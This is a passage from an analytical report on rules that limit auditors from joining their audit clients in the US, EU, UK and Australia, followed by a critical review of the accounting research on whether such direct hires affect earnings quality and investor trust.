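In the magazine *Regulation*, Daugherty and Dickins set out the best-known objections to the waiting period, which concern its cost to companies. They point out that the audit firm has already paid to train a former auditor, and that the auditor's knowledge of the company becomes less useful over a year's wait because the company's practices and staff change. They also cite an experiment by Bowlin and colleagues as evidence that diligent former auditors tend to be sensitive to the penalties for overly aggressive accounting, so a company that hires one may get a more careful finance chief.

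Their main complaint is that the rule treats very different hires alike, whether the person was a partner or a junior and however well the company's board supervises its managers. They compare two companies. One is large and has an independent audit committee, and its chief executive owns under 5 per cent of the shares. The other is small, and its chief executive owns 51 per cent. Investors might not mind the large company hiring its audit manager immediately, but might dislike the small company doing so even after a long gap.

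Daugherty and Dickins would therefore let companies hire whomever they liked but require them to disclose each new hire's rank at the audit firm, years of employment there and years spent on the company's audit. Investors could then mark down the share price if they thought the hire was risky, and companies would stop making hires that investors disliked.

Share price reactions to other disclosures are evidence that investors use this kind of information. Prices fell when companies first admitted serious weaknesses in their financial controls. They also fell when an auditor resigned, but not when a company dismissed its auditor, which suggests that investors read the details.

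The comparison is not very close, because investors learn of a known problem when a company admits to weak controls, but only of a possible one when it announces a new controller. They can't see whether the audit team will be too trusting. The article doesn't measure how investors react when a company hires a former auditor. It also doesn't estimate what the waiting period costs companies or what its proposed alternative would cost, so its claim that disclosure would be more efficient is plausible but unproven.

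Disclosure also does not remove a new executive's inside knowledge of the audit. Investors who learn that the new controller helped to plan last year's audit can sell their shares, but they cannot change this year's plan. Daugherty and Dickins suggest that companies should also have adequate safeguards. Those would help if somebody made sure that they worked, which was the SEC's concern about the Board's standard in 2000. That standard had already required companies to tell shareholders about a new executive's past at the audit firm. It applied only to hires after December 2000, so there was little time to see whether it worked before Congress acted.

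The complaint that the rule treats everybody alike is partly mistaken. Daugherty and Dickins write that it applies whether someone spent one day or five years on the audit, but the ten-hour threshold usually excludes a person who helped for a single day. The rule also covers only posts with influence over the accounts, and a company that badly wants someone can still change auditors. Daugherty and Dickins are right that, except in an emergency, the rule makes no allowance for good supervision by the board. A narrower rule could exempt junior staff at little risk, but it would help companies very little because junior auditors rarely go straight into senior finance posts.

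### Enforcement and hiring since 2002

No SEC case under the one-year rule has come to light, but regulators have punished breaches of related rules. The SEC fined a small accounting firm and two of its partners $50,000 after the partners stayed in charge of clients' audits into a sixth year, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Fines Accountants $50,000 for Violating Auditor Independence Rules*. The SEC alleged that this put the clients in breach too, because each had filed at least one quarterly report without an independent review. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors of public companies, punished a similar sixth-year breach in the audit of the software company NetSol, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions former BF Borgers partner*.

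The SEC has also brought cases against large firms under other independence rules. Its *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* against PricewaterhouseCoopers concerned improper conduct in 19 engagements for 15 companies, including banned consulting work for one of them. The SEC (2021) announced in August that Ernst & Young, three of its current and former partners and a company's chief accounting officer would pay more than $10 million in total. The SEC had accused the firm and the partners of interfering in the company's choice of auditor.

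A lack of cases under the one-year rule could mean that firms obey it. Compliance is fairly easy, since the firm knows who worked on the audit and the company usually announces its new finance chief. An outsider would find it much harder to spot a breach involving a less prominent hire, such as a director of financial reporting who had spent 30 hours on the audit. The lack of cases is therefore better evidence of compliance for top posts than for the others on the SEC's list.

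It is also difficult to tell how much the rule changed hiring. The 1999 figure of 33 per cent is a poor baseline because it includes people who had left the audit firm many years earlier, whom the rule does not affect. A useful count would separate people who went straight from the audit team to a senior finance post from those who waited or spent time at another company first. It would also have to allow for companies that had already changed their hiring practices. Geiger and colleagues give the example of Cendant, which announced in its 2002 proxy statement that it would no longer hire people from its auditor who had worked on its audit. Cendant's ban was stricter than the law in that it did not end after a year.

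## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

HIH Insurance, an Australian insurer, went into liquidation in August 2001 with a shortfall of between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion. Three former partners of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had sat on its board. The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by a judge, to find out why HIH had failed. The inquiry helped shape Australia's rules on auditors who join their clients. Those rules differ from the American rule in who must wait, how long they must wait, and who breaks the law if they don't.

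### The former partners at HIH

Two of the three had moved to HIH very quickly. According to Allan, in *The HIH Collapse*, one had run the HIH audit and became the company's finance chief the day after he resigned from Andersen. Another had played a significant part in the audit for 25 years and joined the board five months after he retired. The remaining one became chairman while still receiving benefits from Andersen, and joined the audit committee 17 months after retiring. An audit committee is supposed to oversee the auditor, but HIH's did not have a single independent director. (Geiger and colleagues, relying on a press report from 2001, list the chairman and the finance chief in addition to three directors. Allan, who works from the Commission's report, counts them among the three.)

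Andersen's audits of HIH were poor, and Andersen seems to have trusted the company too much. An insurer's largest liability is the money it sets aside for future claims, and HIH set aside far too little. Andersen relied on short extracts from the reports of the actuary who estimated those claims, and hired no expert to check them. It also relied on HIH's internal auditors without testing their work, although Andersen's manual required such tests and its team had found weaknesses in the internal audit. Throughout this time, Andersen's risk-scoring system gave HIH the highest possible risk rating.

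This leniency may have had causes other than loyalty to former colleagues. An Andersen partner told the Commission that resisting HIH's managers would have made it harder to sell them other services. In 1999 the partner who had long led the audit was replaced in that role after meeting the non-executive directors without senior managers present. Any auditor who knew about this had a reason to avoid upsetting HIH's managers, whether or not those managers had once worked at Andersen.

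The lawyer assisting the Commission argued that Andersen had not been independent in fact when it audited HIH in 1999 and 2000, but the Commission found only that Andersen had not appeared independent. It borrowed a test that courts use for judges, under which an auditor fails to appear independent if the circumstances could lead an informed observer to perceive bias. An auditor can easily fail that test when three of its former partners sit on the client's board. The finding supports rules that protect confidence in audits, but it does not establish that the former partners caused Andersen's mistakes.

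### Australia's two-year wait

Before the Commission reported, the Australian government had proposed a two-year wait as part of CLERP 9, a package that responded to an earlier inquiry into auditor independence, the Ramsay report. The Australian Treasury said at the time that the final version would need to take account of the Commission's recommendations.

The HIH Royal Commission recommended that partners who had worked on a client's audit wait longer than two years. As Treasurer, Costello (2003) accepted this recommendation in *Government’s Response to the Recommendations of the HIH Royal Commission*, but after consulting on its bill, the government kept the wait at two years. The Australian Treasury's *Summary of Implementation of HIH Royal Commission Recommendations* lists the recommendation as implemented only "in part". It also notes that the bill set no wait for partners who had not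 worked on the audit, which suggests that the Commission had wanted one. The government did adopt a limit on how many former partners of the audit firm could hold senior posts at the client. The Parliament of Australia's *Corporate Law Economic Reform Program (Audit Reform and Corporate Disclosure) Act 2004* received assent on 30 June 2004 and added these rules to the Corporations Act.

Under section 324CI of Australia's Corporations Act, a partner who worked on a company's audit and has left the audit firm cannot become an officer of the company for two years. Officers include directors and senior managers who take part in major decisions. The section also covers directors of audit firms that are companies rather than partnerships. Section 324CJ extends the wait to employees of these audit firms who led or reviewed the audit (AustLII, *Corporations Act 2001*). Neither section applies to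 audits of most small private companies.

The two years start on the date of the audit report for the last audit that the person worked on. A partner can therefore spend the two years working on other clients at the audit firm, then join the old client's board immediately after leaving. By then the partner's knowledge of the audit plan will be out of date, but their friendships at the audit firm will not have weakened.

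Australia's waiting period is twice as long as the American one, but it covers fewer people. If a senior manager planned the audit but is only an employee of the audit partnership, neither section prevents her from becoming the client's finance chief immediately. The American rule would cover her because she had worked more than ten hours on the audit.

Australia's waiting period is harder to avoid for the people it does cover. An American company can hire one of its auditors immediately if it changes audit firms. Section 324CI applies whether or not the audit firm still has the client, so an Australian company could not avoid the wait by changing firms.

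### The limit on several former partners

Section 324CK covers companies that take on more than one former partner of their audit firm, as HIH did. It bars a former partner from becoming an officer of a company within five years of leaving the firm that audits it, if another former partner is already an officer there. The rule applies only if the existing officer was a partner at some time while the firm audited the company.

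Suppose a mining company has a director who retired from its audit firm 20 years ago, when the firm already audited the company. A partner who has never worked on the company's audit now retires from the same firm. She cannot join the board for five years, although she could join the day after retiring if the older director were not there.

Unlike a waiting period, this limit addresses the combined influence of several former partners on one board. If only one director is a former partner, the others can question the audit firm's work, but a board with three, including the chairman, may be slow to criticise or replace the firm, however long ago they left it. The limit applies only to former partners and, in audit companies, former directors, so a board could still have several former audit managers from the same firm.

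At HIH, the two-year wait would have stopped the partner in charge of the audit from becoming finance chief the next day, and his colleague of 25 years from joining the board after five months. The chairman's case is less clear because the two-year wait would have applied to him only if he had worked on the HIH audit. Otherwise, he would still have faced the five-year limit if another former partner was already an officer when he arrived.

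### Who breaks the Australian rules

A former auditor who takes a job with a client too soon breaks the law, whereas in the United States the audit firm loses its independence.

The Corporations Act also has a general conflict of interest test for auditors and audit firms. A conflict exists if a reasonable person who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor, or a professional member of the audit team, could not judge impartially. The Act specifically mentions relationships between the firm's former partners and the client. If a partner learns of such a conflict and it remains seven days later, somebody at the firm must tell the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies. For a public company, the audit appointment ends 21 days after that notice unless the firm sends a further notice or ASIC allows more time.

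The Act's general test is easier for an audit firm to pass than the one the Royal Commission used. The Commission considered whether an informed observer *could* perceive bias, whereas the Act's test is whether a reasonable person *would* conclude that the auditor was incapable of impartial judgement. Andersen failed the Commission's test, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that it would have passed the Act's.

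Australian audit firms are also difficult to punish. Australian Treasury's *Regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026) explains that most of the firm's duties fall on the lead auditor, although the firm sets the systems that the lead auditor depends on to check for conflicts. If the firm is a partnership, regulators cannot meaningfully sanction it for decisions that affect audit quality. The Treasury invited comments until August 2026 on options for making firms more accountable, but the government had not approved any of them, and the law had not changed.

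Australia is also stricter about people who move from the client to the auditor. A client's former officers, and former employees who had significant influence over its accounts, cannot join the audit team for any period in which they worked for the client, or for any period that begins within a year after they leave. The controller in the American example, who left in June 2024, could work on the audit of the 2025 accounts under the American rules, but in Australia she would have to wait until the audit of the 2026 accounts.

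### Article 22a of the EU Audit Directive

The European Union's 2006 Audit Directive introduced a two-year waiting period before the partners responsible for auditing a listed company or bank could take a key management position there. Directive 2014/56/EU replaced this with Article 22a, which covers more auditors, more clients and more posts. Member states had to apply the new rules from June 2016.

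Article 22a mainly concerns key audit partners, who have main responsibility for an audit or sign the audit report. It prevents them from taking three kinds of post at the client:

- a key management position
- a seat on the audit committee, or on whatever body does its work
- a non-executive seat on the board, or a seat on the supervisory board that oversees managers in countries such as Germany.

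The wait is at least two years if the client is a public-interest entity (a listed company, a bank, an insurer or another body the member state designates) and at least one year for other clients. The wait starts when the partner stops acting as key audit partner for that client, so the partner can spend it working on other audits at the same firm.

Other partners and employees must wait at least one year after they were directly involved in the audit, even if the client is a public-interest entity. This applies only if they are personally approved as statutory auditors, which means they are licensed to sign audit reports. Two managers might do identical work on a bank's audit, but only the one with the licence would have to wait before becoming its finance chief. The test is easy to apply because regulators keep a register of licensed auditors, but holding a licence is a poor guide to who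 knows the audit plan or has friends on the team.

A directive sets out what member states' national laws must achieve, and the words "at least" allow those laws to be stricter. France's law already was, as its Financial Security Act of 2003 barred auditors from becoming managers or employees of a company within five years of auditing it. France appears to have shortened this to three years when it adopted the 2014 reforms, still longer than Article 22a requires. The French ban also covers ordinary employment, so an auditor who signed a company's accounts cannot avoid it by taking a junior job there.

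The duty to wait falls on the individual auditor. The directive leaves most details of the penalties to member states, but their regulators must be able to publish breaches, order people to stop them, impose fines, and ban people for up to three years from auditing or from serving in the management of a public-interest entity. Germany, for example, can fine an auditor who takes a management post at a client too soon. A ban could deter auditors more than a fine, because it can take away the job they broke the rule to get.

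Article 22a has no exception for emergencies. The American rules have one, and PricewaterhouseCoopers relied on it to continue auditing Colonial, an American bank that had given a top finance post to a senior manager from its audit. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door* (Kotb, Halabi and Elbardan, 2018) reports that this drew criticism from Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC.

### The United Kingdom

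British auditors have had a two-year rule since 2004, when the Auditing Practices Board issued its first ethical standards. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, now sets the rule in its Ethical Standard. The 2024 edition took effect that December.

The standard applies when a partner leaves the audit firm and becomes an executive or non-executive director of the client, or takes a key management position there. The firm must resign as auditor if, at any time in the previous two years, the partner led or reviewed the audit, was another key partner on it, or supervised partners in any of those roles. The British rule is closer in effect to the American one than to Article 22a, because the client loses its auditor.

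If the person was a more junior member of the audit team, the firm need not resign but must consider whether the remaining team is suitable. For team members who expect to take a job at the client, the standard has much the same safeguards as those the Independence Standards Board set in 2000. In effect, Britain has a waiting period for partners and safeguards for everyone else.

The FRC has enforced the British rules at least once. A former partner of the accounting firm KPMG became a non-executive director of the car dealer Pendragon nine months after stepping down from the partnership. He had advised the company in the meantime, according to Kotb and colleagues. KPMG then audited Pendragon's accounts for 2010 and 2011. The FRC fined the firm £162,500 because its procedures were not good enough to decide whether the appointment meant it had to resign as auditor.

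The sum was small for one of the world's four largest accounting firms, and the case concerned the firm's procedures rather than any error in Pendragon's accounts. The rule may also be hard to follow, because a firm cannot control which jobs a former partner takes and may learn of a board appointment only when the company announces it.

### The international code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that many countries use as the basis for their own. The code has no legal force until a country or professional body adopts it. Australia's professional code follows it closely, so Australian audit firms have to meet its requirements as well as those of the Corporations Act.

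The code's waiting period applies when a key audit partner of a public-interest entity joins that client as a director or officer, or in a job with significant influence over the accounts. The audit firm's independence is then compromised unless the client has issued audited accounts covering at least twelve months since the person stopped being a key audit partner and the person was not on the team that audited those accounts.

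Under this rule, someone else must lead a full year's audit before the former partner joins the company, which gives them a chance to find anything the partner missed or let pass. The twelve-month condition prevents a company from shortening the wait by changing its financial year and publishing accounts for only three months. If the company publishes its accounts late, the wait becomes longer.

The audit firm's senior or managing partner instead has to wait twelve months after giving up that post. This partner may never have worked on the client's audit but had authority over everyone who did. The code also makes an exception for mergers, similar to the American one.

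The code requires former partners and team members who hold influential posts at any audit client to cut any significant connection with the firm. It also requires audit team members to tell the firm when they start discussing a job with a client.

### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Posts | Length of wait | Who is penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and concurring partners, and anyone with more than ten hours on the audit | Any with influence over the financial statements, including board seats | Until the firm completes another annual audit, about 11 to 24 months | The audit firm, which loses its independence |
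| European Union | Key audit partners | Key management, audit committee, non-executive or supervisory board | Two years for public-interest entities, one year for others | The former auditor, under national law |
| European Union | Other approved auditors who worked on the audit | The same | One year | The former auditor, under national law |
| United Kingdom | Partners who led, reviewed or supervised the audit, and other key partners on it | Director or key management | Two years | The audit firm, which must resign |
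| Australia | Partners who worked on the audit, and their equivalents in audit companies | Director or other officer | Two years from the audit report | The former auditor |
| Australia | Any former partner, if another is already an officer of the client | Director or other officer | Five years from leaving the firm | The former partner who arrives second |
| IESBA code | Key audit partners of public-interest entities | Director, officer or influential finance post | Until the client issues a full year's accounts that the person did not help to audit | The audit firm, whose independence is compromised |

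An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a listed company publishes its 2024 accounts on 10 March 2025. The lead audit partner signs the audit report that day, does no more work for the company and leaves her firm on 30 June. The company wants her to join its audit committee as a non-executive director. It publishes its 2025 accounts, with a new lead partner's audit report, on 6 March 2026.

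Under the IESBA code, she can join as soon as the 2025 accounts are published on 6 March 2026. Under the American rule, she can start the following day. In the EU, the UK and Australia, she has to wait until about 10 March 2027. If the Australian company already has another former partner of her firm on its board, she has to wait until the end of June 2030.

If she joins in September 2025 instead, the American audit firm can no longer audit the company, and the British firm has to resign. Under the IESBA code, the firm's independence is also compromised. In the EU and Australia, she herself breaks the law by joining.

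The dates would be very different if she also spent some time in April 2025 helping her successor plan the audit of the 2025 accounts. Under the American rule and the IESBA code, she would have to wait until the company published its 2026 accounts, probably in March 2027. The European and British dates would move by only a month, to April 2027, so the wait would be almost the same under all of these rules. In Australia, on a literal reading, the two years would start with the report on the 2025 accounts, and she would have to wait until March 2028.

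### Whether a longer wait helps

Kotb and colleagues searched for published and unpublished research on auditors who join their clients and found 47 works. They judged the evidence on cooling-off periods inconclusive. Most of the research was American, so there is little evidence on whether Europe or Australia gains anything from the second year of cooling-off. The studies also disagreed on whether these moves make auditors look less independent. Ahmad (2015) was among those that found they do, but Sori and Mohamad (2008) generally did not support the concern.

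According to Kotb and colleagues, Malaysia, the UK, Australia and Germany had a two-year wait, while Singapore and Hong Kong had a one-year wait. Comparing these countries would not isolate the effect of the wait, because they also differ in how they supervise auditors, how easily investors can sue, and who owns the companies. Comparing Australia before and after 2004 would not isolate it either, because the same reforms also made lead partners hand over a listed company's audit after five years and made chief executives and finance chiefs vouch for the accounts.

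The 2014 EU directive may offer a better test. It extended the cooling-off period to non-executive and audit committee seats, and to companies that are not public-interest entities. Rules in some countries, such as France, had long been stricter, so researchers could compare companies that the change affected with similar companies in those countries. They would need to find enough former partners who took such seats, which could be difficult in small countries.

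For now, the best argument for a second year is about appearances. A two-year wait is longer than the 18 months of doubt that Imhoff found among bankers and analysts, while the American wait can be shorter. But those bankers and analysts were Americans who answered nearly fifty years ago, when no wait was compulsory.

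## Finance chiefs hired straight from the auditor

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act targets moves from the audit team straight into a senior finance post at the client. Livent, a Canadian theatre producer, made such a hire when it appointed Maria Messina, the Deloitte partner who ran its audit, as finance chief. Baber, Krishnan and Zhang (2014), in *Investor perceptions of the earnings quality consequences of hiring an affiliated auditor*, quote a newspaper's complaint that the appointment made it easier to hide a fraud from Deloitte.

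To learn how often such hires do harm, researchers have compared direct hires (people who go from an audit firm to its client at once or within a year) with finance officers who came from somewhere else. They mostly study hires from before 2002, because the Act made later ones so disruptive. In 2004, for example, Grant Thornton resigned as auditor of Peoples Community Bank after one of its managers became the bank's finance chief.

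### The modified Jones model

Most of this research relies on abnormal accruals, the unexplained part of the gap between profit and cash flow. Researchers usually estimate them with a modified version of a model that Jones published in 1991.

Researchers first calculate a company's total accruals for the year. They take the growth in its current assets other than cash, mainly stock and receivables (bills that customers have not yet paid). They then subtract the growth in its current liabilities other than debt, mainly bills the company has yet to pay. They also subtract depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines.

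The model then estimates what those accruals would normally be. In the version that Geiger and colleagues used, with A standing for the company's total assets at the end of the previous year, the formula is:

accruals ÷ A = a × (1 ÷ A) + b × (change in sales − change in receivables) ÷ A + c × (plant and equipment) ÷ A + e

Dividing everything by A makes large and small companies comparable. The term with a allows for a fixed amount of accruals, regardless of the company's size. The term with b allows for growth, since a company that sells more usually holds more stock and owes its suppliers more. The term with c allows for depreciation, which is larger at a company with a lot of machinery. Researchers estimate a, b and c from other companies in the same industry. The remainder, e, is the abnormal accrual.

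Jones's original model did not subtract the change in receivables, so a manager who invented credit sales would also raise the accruals that the model predicted, and so hide part of the manipulation. The modified model fixes this by treating all growth in unpaid customer bills as suspicious. As a result, an honest company whose credit sales are growing quickly can look as if it is manipulating its profit.

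Here is an example with invented numbers. A company had total assets of $200 million at the end of last year. This year its inventory rises by $6 million, its receivables by $10 million and the bills it owes by $4 million, and depreciation is $9 million. Its accruals are therefore 6 + 10 − 4 − 9 = $3 million. Its sales grow by $30 million, and its plant and equipment cost $120 million. Suppose the figures for its industry are a = 0.4 (in millions of dollars), b = 0.10 and c = −0.06.

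| Part of the formula | Calculation | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 0.4 ÷ 200 | 0.2% |
| Growth | 0.10 × (30 − 10) ÷ 200 | 1.0% |
| Depreciation | −0.06 × 120 ÷ 200 | −3.6% |
| Expected accruals | Sum of the above | −2.4% |
| Actual accruals | 3 ÷ 200 | 1.5% |
| Abnormal accruals | 1.5 − (−2.4) | 3.9% |

The company's profit is $7.8 million higher than the model predicts from its cash flow. Its managers may have overvalued the inventory or counted next year's sales early. But the model can't distinguish either of these from a legitimate cause, such as filling a new warehouse the week before the year ended.

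### Why researchers drop the plus and minus signs

Managers sometimes want to report lower profit. A new finance chief, for example, might take large losses in the first year, blame them on their predecessor and show an improvement afterwards. If one company overstates its profit by 5 per cent of assets and another understates it by 5 per cent, their average abnormal accrual is zero, although both have misreported. Researchers therefore often ignore the sign and average the sizes, which gives 5 per cent.

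At the companies with direct hires in Geiger and colleagues' study, signed abnormal accruals averaged −0.3 per cent of assets. About half of the companies were above zero, so positive and negative values largely offset each other in the average. Geiger and colleagues therefore switched to absolute values, as earlier researchers had done.

A serious drawback of absolute values is that every error in the model counts as manipulation, so a company with an erratic but honest business gets a high score. The average absolute value is also bound to be above zero, so a group's average above zero is not evidence of manipulation. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless treated that result as initial support for their theory that companies which hired from their auditor managed their earnings. Companies that had hired from elsewhere passed the same test just as easily, so only the difference between the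 groups is informative.

### The 2002 draft

Geiger and colleagues looked for direct hires by searching a news database for new finance chiefs, controllers and similar officers at companies listed on the two main New York exchanges. They left out banks, other financial companies and utilities. Of the 1,128 people who took such posts between 1989 and 1999, 129 had been managers or partners at the company's own audit firm, had come directly from it, and had joined a company with complete data.

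Geiger and colleagues matched 116 of these direct hires with someone hired from outside auditing. The two had started within a year of each other, in the same job and industry, at companies of similar size. The researchers also found 73 people who had come from an audit firm other than the company's own. These people were a useful addition because a former auditor might run a finance department differently wherever he or she had trained. But the researchers could not match these 73 individually, and more of them worked in service industries.

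The table gives the average absolute abnormal accruals in each group, as a percentage of assets.

| | Direct hires (116) | Hires from outside auditing (116) | Hires from other audit firms (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the hire | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.9 |
| Year of the hire | 11.0 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Year after the hire | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

In the year of the hire, the companies with direct hires were 2.3 percentage points above the matched companies and 3.4 points above those that had hired from other audit firms. If direct hires made no difference, gaps this large would appear by chance less than 5% of the time. The gaps were slightly larger for short-term accruals alone, which managers can adjust more easily. In the other two years, the groups did not differ significantly.

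In the email that accompanied the draft, Geiger told the SEC that direct hiring led to excessive earnings management. The draft's own figures did not support so strong a claim. Comparing three groups with each other makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, the difference in total accruals from the matched companies was no longer significant, and the difference in short-term accruals was only just significant. The gap was also smaller for medians than for averages, which suggests that a few companies with very large accruals strongly influenced the results.

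Geiger and colleagues found no sign that, on average, auditors go easy on a future employer in the year before the hire. Companies about to hire their auditor had much the same abnormal accruals as the others. This is only weak reassurance, because an auditor can do a client favours that never show up in accruals. For example, Jack Atchison, the Arthur Young partner in charge of auditing the bank Lincoln Savings and Loan, wrote letters to regulators and senators in support of Lincoln, and later became a senior vice president of its parent company.

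The researchers also expected the problem to have worsened during the 1990s, as the SEC's chair had been warning about earnings management in general. They found no significant difference between direct hires made up to 1994 and those made later.

### What changed in the published version

Geiger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they published the paper in January 2005. Abnormal accruals were no greater immediately before or after a direct hire than at other companies, and the results generally did not support the regulators' concerns. By then the SEC's rule had been in force for well over a year.

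The published study covered eleven years, like the draft, but the researchers added a third comparison group of companies that kept their existing finance officers. According to Kotb and colleagues, the researchers also looked at non-operating accruals, such as write-downs and restructuring charges.

The most important change was probably from comparing the level of abnormal accruals in each group to comparing how much their absolute values changed around the hire. Bird and colleagues explain that with the second test, used in the published version, they found no significant difference between companies with direct hires and other hiring companies.

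The averages in the draft help explain the reversal. At companies with direct hires, average abnormal accruals barely changed, from 11.2 the year before the hire to 11.0 in the year of the hire. The gap opened because the averages for the other two groups fell, by 1.7 and 3.3 points.

Abnormal accruals normally seem to fall after a new finance chief arrives. Geiger and North (2006), in *Does hiring a new CFO change things?*, found this at 712 companies. On the draft's figures, the fall came a year late at companies with direct hires. The delay could be chance. Or perhaps a finance chief from outside goes through the accounts and corrects the doubtful estimates, while a former auditor who approved them last year has less reason to touch them. If so, that would be a real drawback of direct hiring, although a much milder one than helping to hide a fraud.

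Comparing changes is usually better than comparing levels, because it removes lasting differences between companies. If one group has more erratic businesses than another, its abnormal accruals will be high every year, but the change from one year to the next will not be affected. Here, though, the three groups started at similar levels, so there was little such difference to remove. A change is also the difference between two noisy figures, so it will be noisier than either of them unless a company's abnormal accruals are very similar from year to year. A test of changes can therefore miss a real effect that a test of levels would detect.

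The published version shows that the draft's result depended on how the researchers made the comparison, which is a good reason not to rely on the draft. The 2005 paper is therefore the one to cite, and it doesn't support the waiting period, although it doesn't prove that direct hires are harmless either.

### Whether direct hires push profit upwards

In a 2004 paper, Dowdell and Krishnan studied finance chiefs who had come from their company's audit firm. Bird and colleagues report that the study found higher signed abnormal accruals at companies with direct hires, but no difference in absolute values. In their draft, Geiger and colleagues had instead found larger absolute values, with signed values averaging roughly zero.

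The direction matters a great deal to investors, who lose money when a company overstates its profit and the truth comes out. A lenient audit is therefore most dangerous when it lets a company overstate its profit. Dowdell and Krishnan's finding fits that worry better than the draft's does. Signed values can also rise without absolute values getting larger. If one company moves from −4 to −2 per cent and another from 2 to 4 per cent, both have shifted upwards by two percentage points, but the average absolute size is unchanged.

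Shifts like this can happen without manipulation. A company that is doing well tends to have more inventory and more unpaid customer bills, which can raise its accruals.

Dowdell and Krishnan's paper compares finance chiefs who joined within a year of leaving the audit firm with those who joined later. That comparison would be the most useful part of the paper for judging the law, but later writers disagree about what it found. Kotb and colleagues write that the two groups had the same level of accruals. Daugherty and Dickins, writing in a Cato Institute magazine, cite the paper as evidence that the link with earnings management varies with the length of the gap and the person's former rank. A year's wait would make little difference to accruals if Kotb and colleagues are right, but it might help if Daugherty and Dickins are.

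### How share prices reacted

Geiger, Lennox and North (2007), in *The hiring of accounting and finance officers from audit firms*, gauged investors' views by measuring how share prices moved over the three days around the announcement of a new finance or accounting officer. They used abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that the market's movement does not explain. If the market goes up by 1 per cent and a company's shares go up by 3 per cent, the abnormal return is roughly 2 per cent.

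Their sample was much larger than the earlier one. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), the researchers found 3,176 new officers between January 1985 and July 2002, when companies could still legally hire directly from their own audit firm. Only 193 of these officers, or 6.1 per cent, had come that way. Unlike the 1999 figure of 33 per cent, this one leaves out people who had left the audit firm long before.

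Shares rose by an average of 1.2 per cent when a company announced a direct hire, compared with 0.2 per cent for all the appointments in the sample. At smaller companies the rise was 2.2 per cent, or about $1.1 million for a company worth $50 million. The researchers still found a positive reaction at small companies after allowing for other differences between the companies.

Daugherty and Dickins suggested that investors might dislike a direct hire at a small company whose chief executive owned most of the shares. But investors welcomed direct hires at small companies in general more than at larger ones. This result also supports the Independence Standards Board's concern about small companies.

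Investors might have been pleased for at least two reasons. The former auditor knows the company, and has also seen its books, so the decision to join suggests that there is nothing terrible in them. Neither reason is evidence about the quality of the next audit. A price rise reflects everything that investors expect from the hire, and they could expect slightly weaker audits and still think that the company had gained overall.

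Because investors can be wrong, Geiger, Lennox and North also examined the companies' accounts. Signed (positive or negative) abnormal accruals were similar after direct hires and other hires. Of the companies with direct hires, 0.5 per cent later appeared in the SEC's published enforcement actions over misleading accounts, compared with 3.1 per cent of the others.

HKUST describes this as strong evidence that direct hires did not damage financial reporting. The evidence is weaker than that, because 0.5 per cent of 193 is one company, and the rate at the other companies would have produced only about six. The difference is probably not just luck, but it could easily come from differences between the companies. An enforcement action also requires somebody to discover the false accounts. The main fear about direct hires is that a former auditor knows how to stop the auditors from finding out,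 and a company where that worked would be counted as having no false accounts.

The researchers concluded that the waiting period might have been unnecessary and would do little to protect shareholders. Direct hires were rare, which supports the claim that the rule does little, but also means that it imposes little burden. If only about one appointment in sixteen was a direct hire, the restriction would not have affected most companies.

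### Whether investors still trusted the profit figures

Baber and colleagues also studied investors, but they looked at how investors responded to a company's profits in the years before and after the hire. Their measure was the earnings response coefficient, which is how strongly a share price reacts when profit differs from what analysts forecast. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

abnormal return = constant + coefficient × profit surprise

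In another invented example, a company's profit per share beats the forecast by an amount equal to 1 per cent of its share price. The shares rise by 3 per cent, so the coefficient is 3. A few years later the company beats the forecast by the same amount, but the shares rise by only 2 per cent. The coefficient has fallen to 2, possibly because investors have less faith in the profit figure.

The researchers compared 62 direct hires with other new financial executives, using quarterly profits over six years around the hire. The coefficient fell after direct hires but not after the other hires. The result changed little when they left out clients of Arthur Andersen, companies that changed auditors, or the turbulent years 2001 and 2002.

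They then looked for signs that the profit figures had actually become less reliable, including signs of fraud. They concluded that investors' perceptions explained the drop in trust better than any real decline in quality. If so, direct hires damaged the appearance of independence but had little effect on independence in fact. Bankers and analysts in earlier surveys had voiced similar doubts about hypothetical auditors. The new evidence is better because these investors were trading with their own or their clients' money.

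The drop in trust was smaller at companies whose audit committees already met standards that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later imposed. Those standards required committee members to be independent and companies to disclose whether the committee had a financial expert. The Act also stopped direct hires by imposing a waiting period, but stronger audit committees might have removed part of the problem without one.

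Investors welcomed direct hires but then trusted the resulting profits less. These findings are compatible, because an investor could believe both that a new finance chief will run the company well and that he or she will get an easier audit. The samples also differed. Share prices rose mainly at small companies, while Baber and colleagues could only use companies that analysts covered, and analysts tend to ignore small ones. Small companies may gain the most from direct hires, while larger ones may benefit less and still have investors trust their profits less.

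The coefficient can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Share prices tend to react more strongly to profits at growing companies, because investors expect a good year to lead to more good years. If a young company hires from its auditor when it is growing fastest, its coefficient may fall as growth slows. Baber and colleagues tried to account for this by pairing each company that made a direct hire with another that had seemed about as likely to make one. The pairing helps only as far as they could measure what makes such a hire likely.

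### The limits of this evidence

All of these studies have few cases. Even a group of 116 is small because abnormal accruals vary so much. Given the variation in the 2002 draft, a comparison of two groups of that size would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 3.4 per cent of assets or more. That is nearly 40 per cent above the average for the matched companies. A smaller effect could matter to investors and still go undetected, so finding no significant difference is not strong evidence that there is none.

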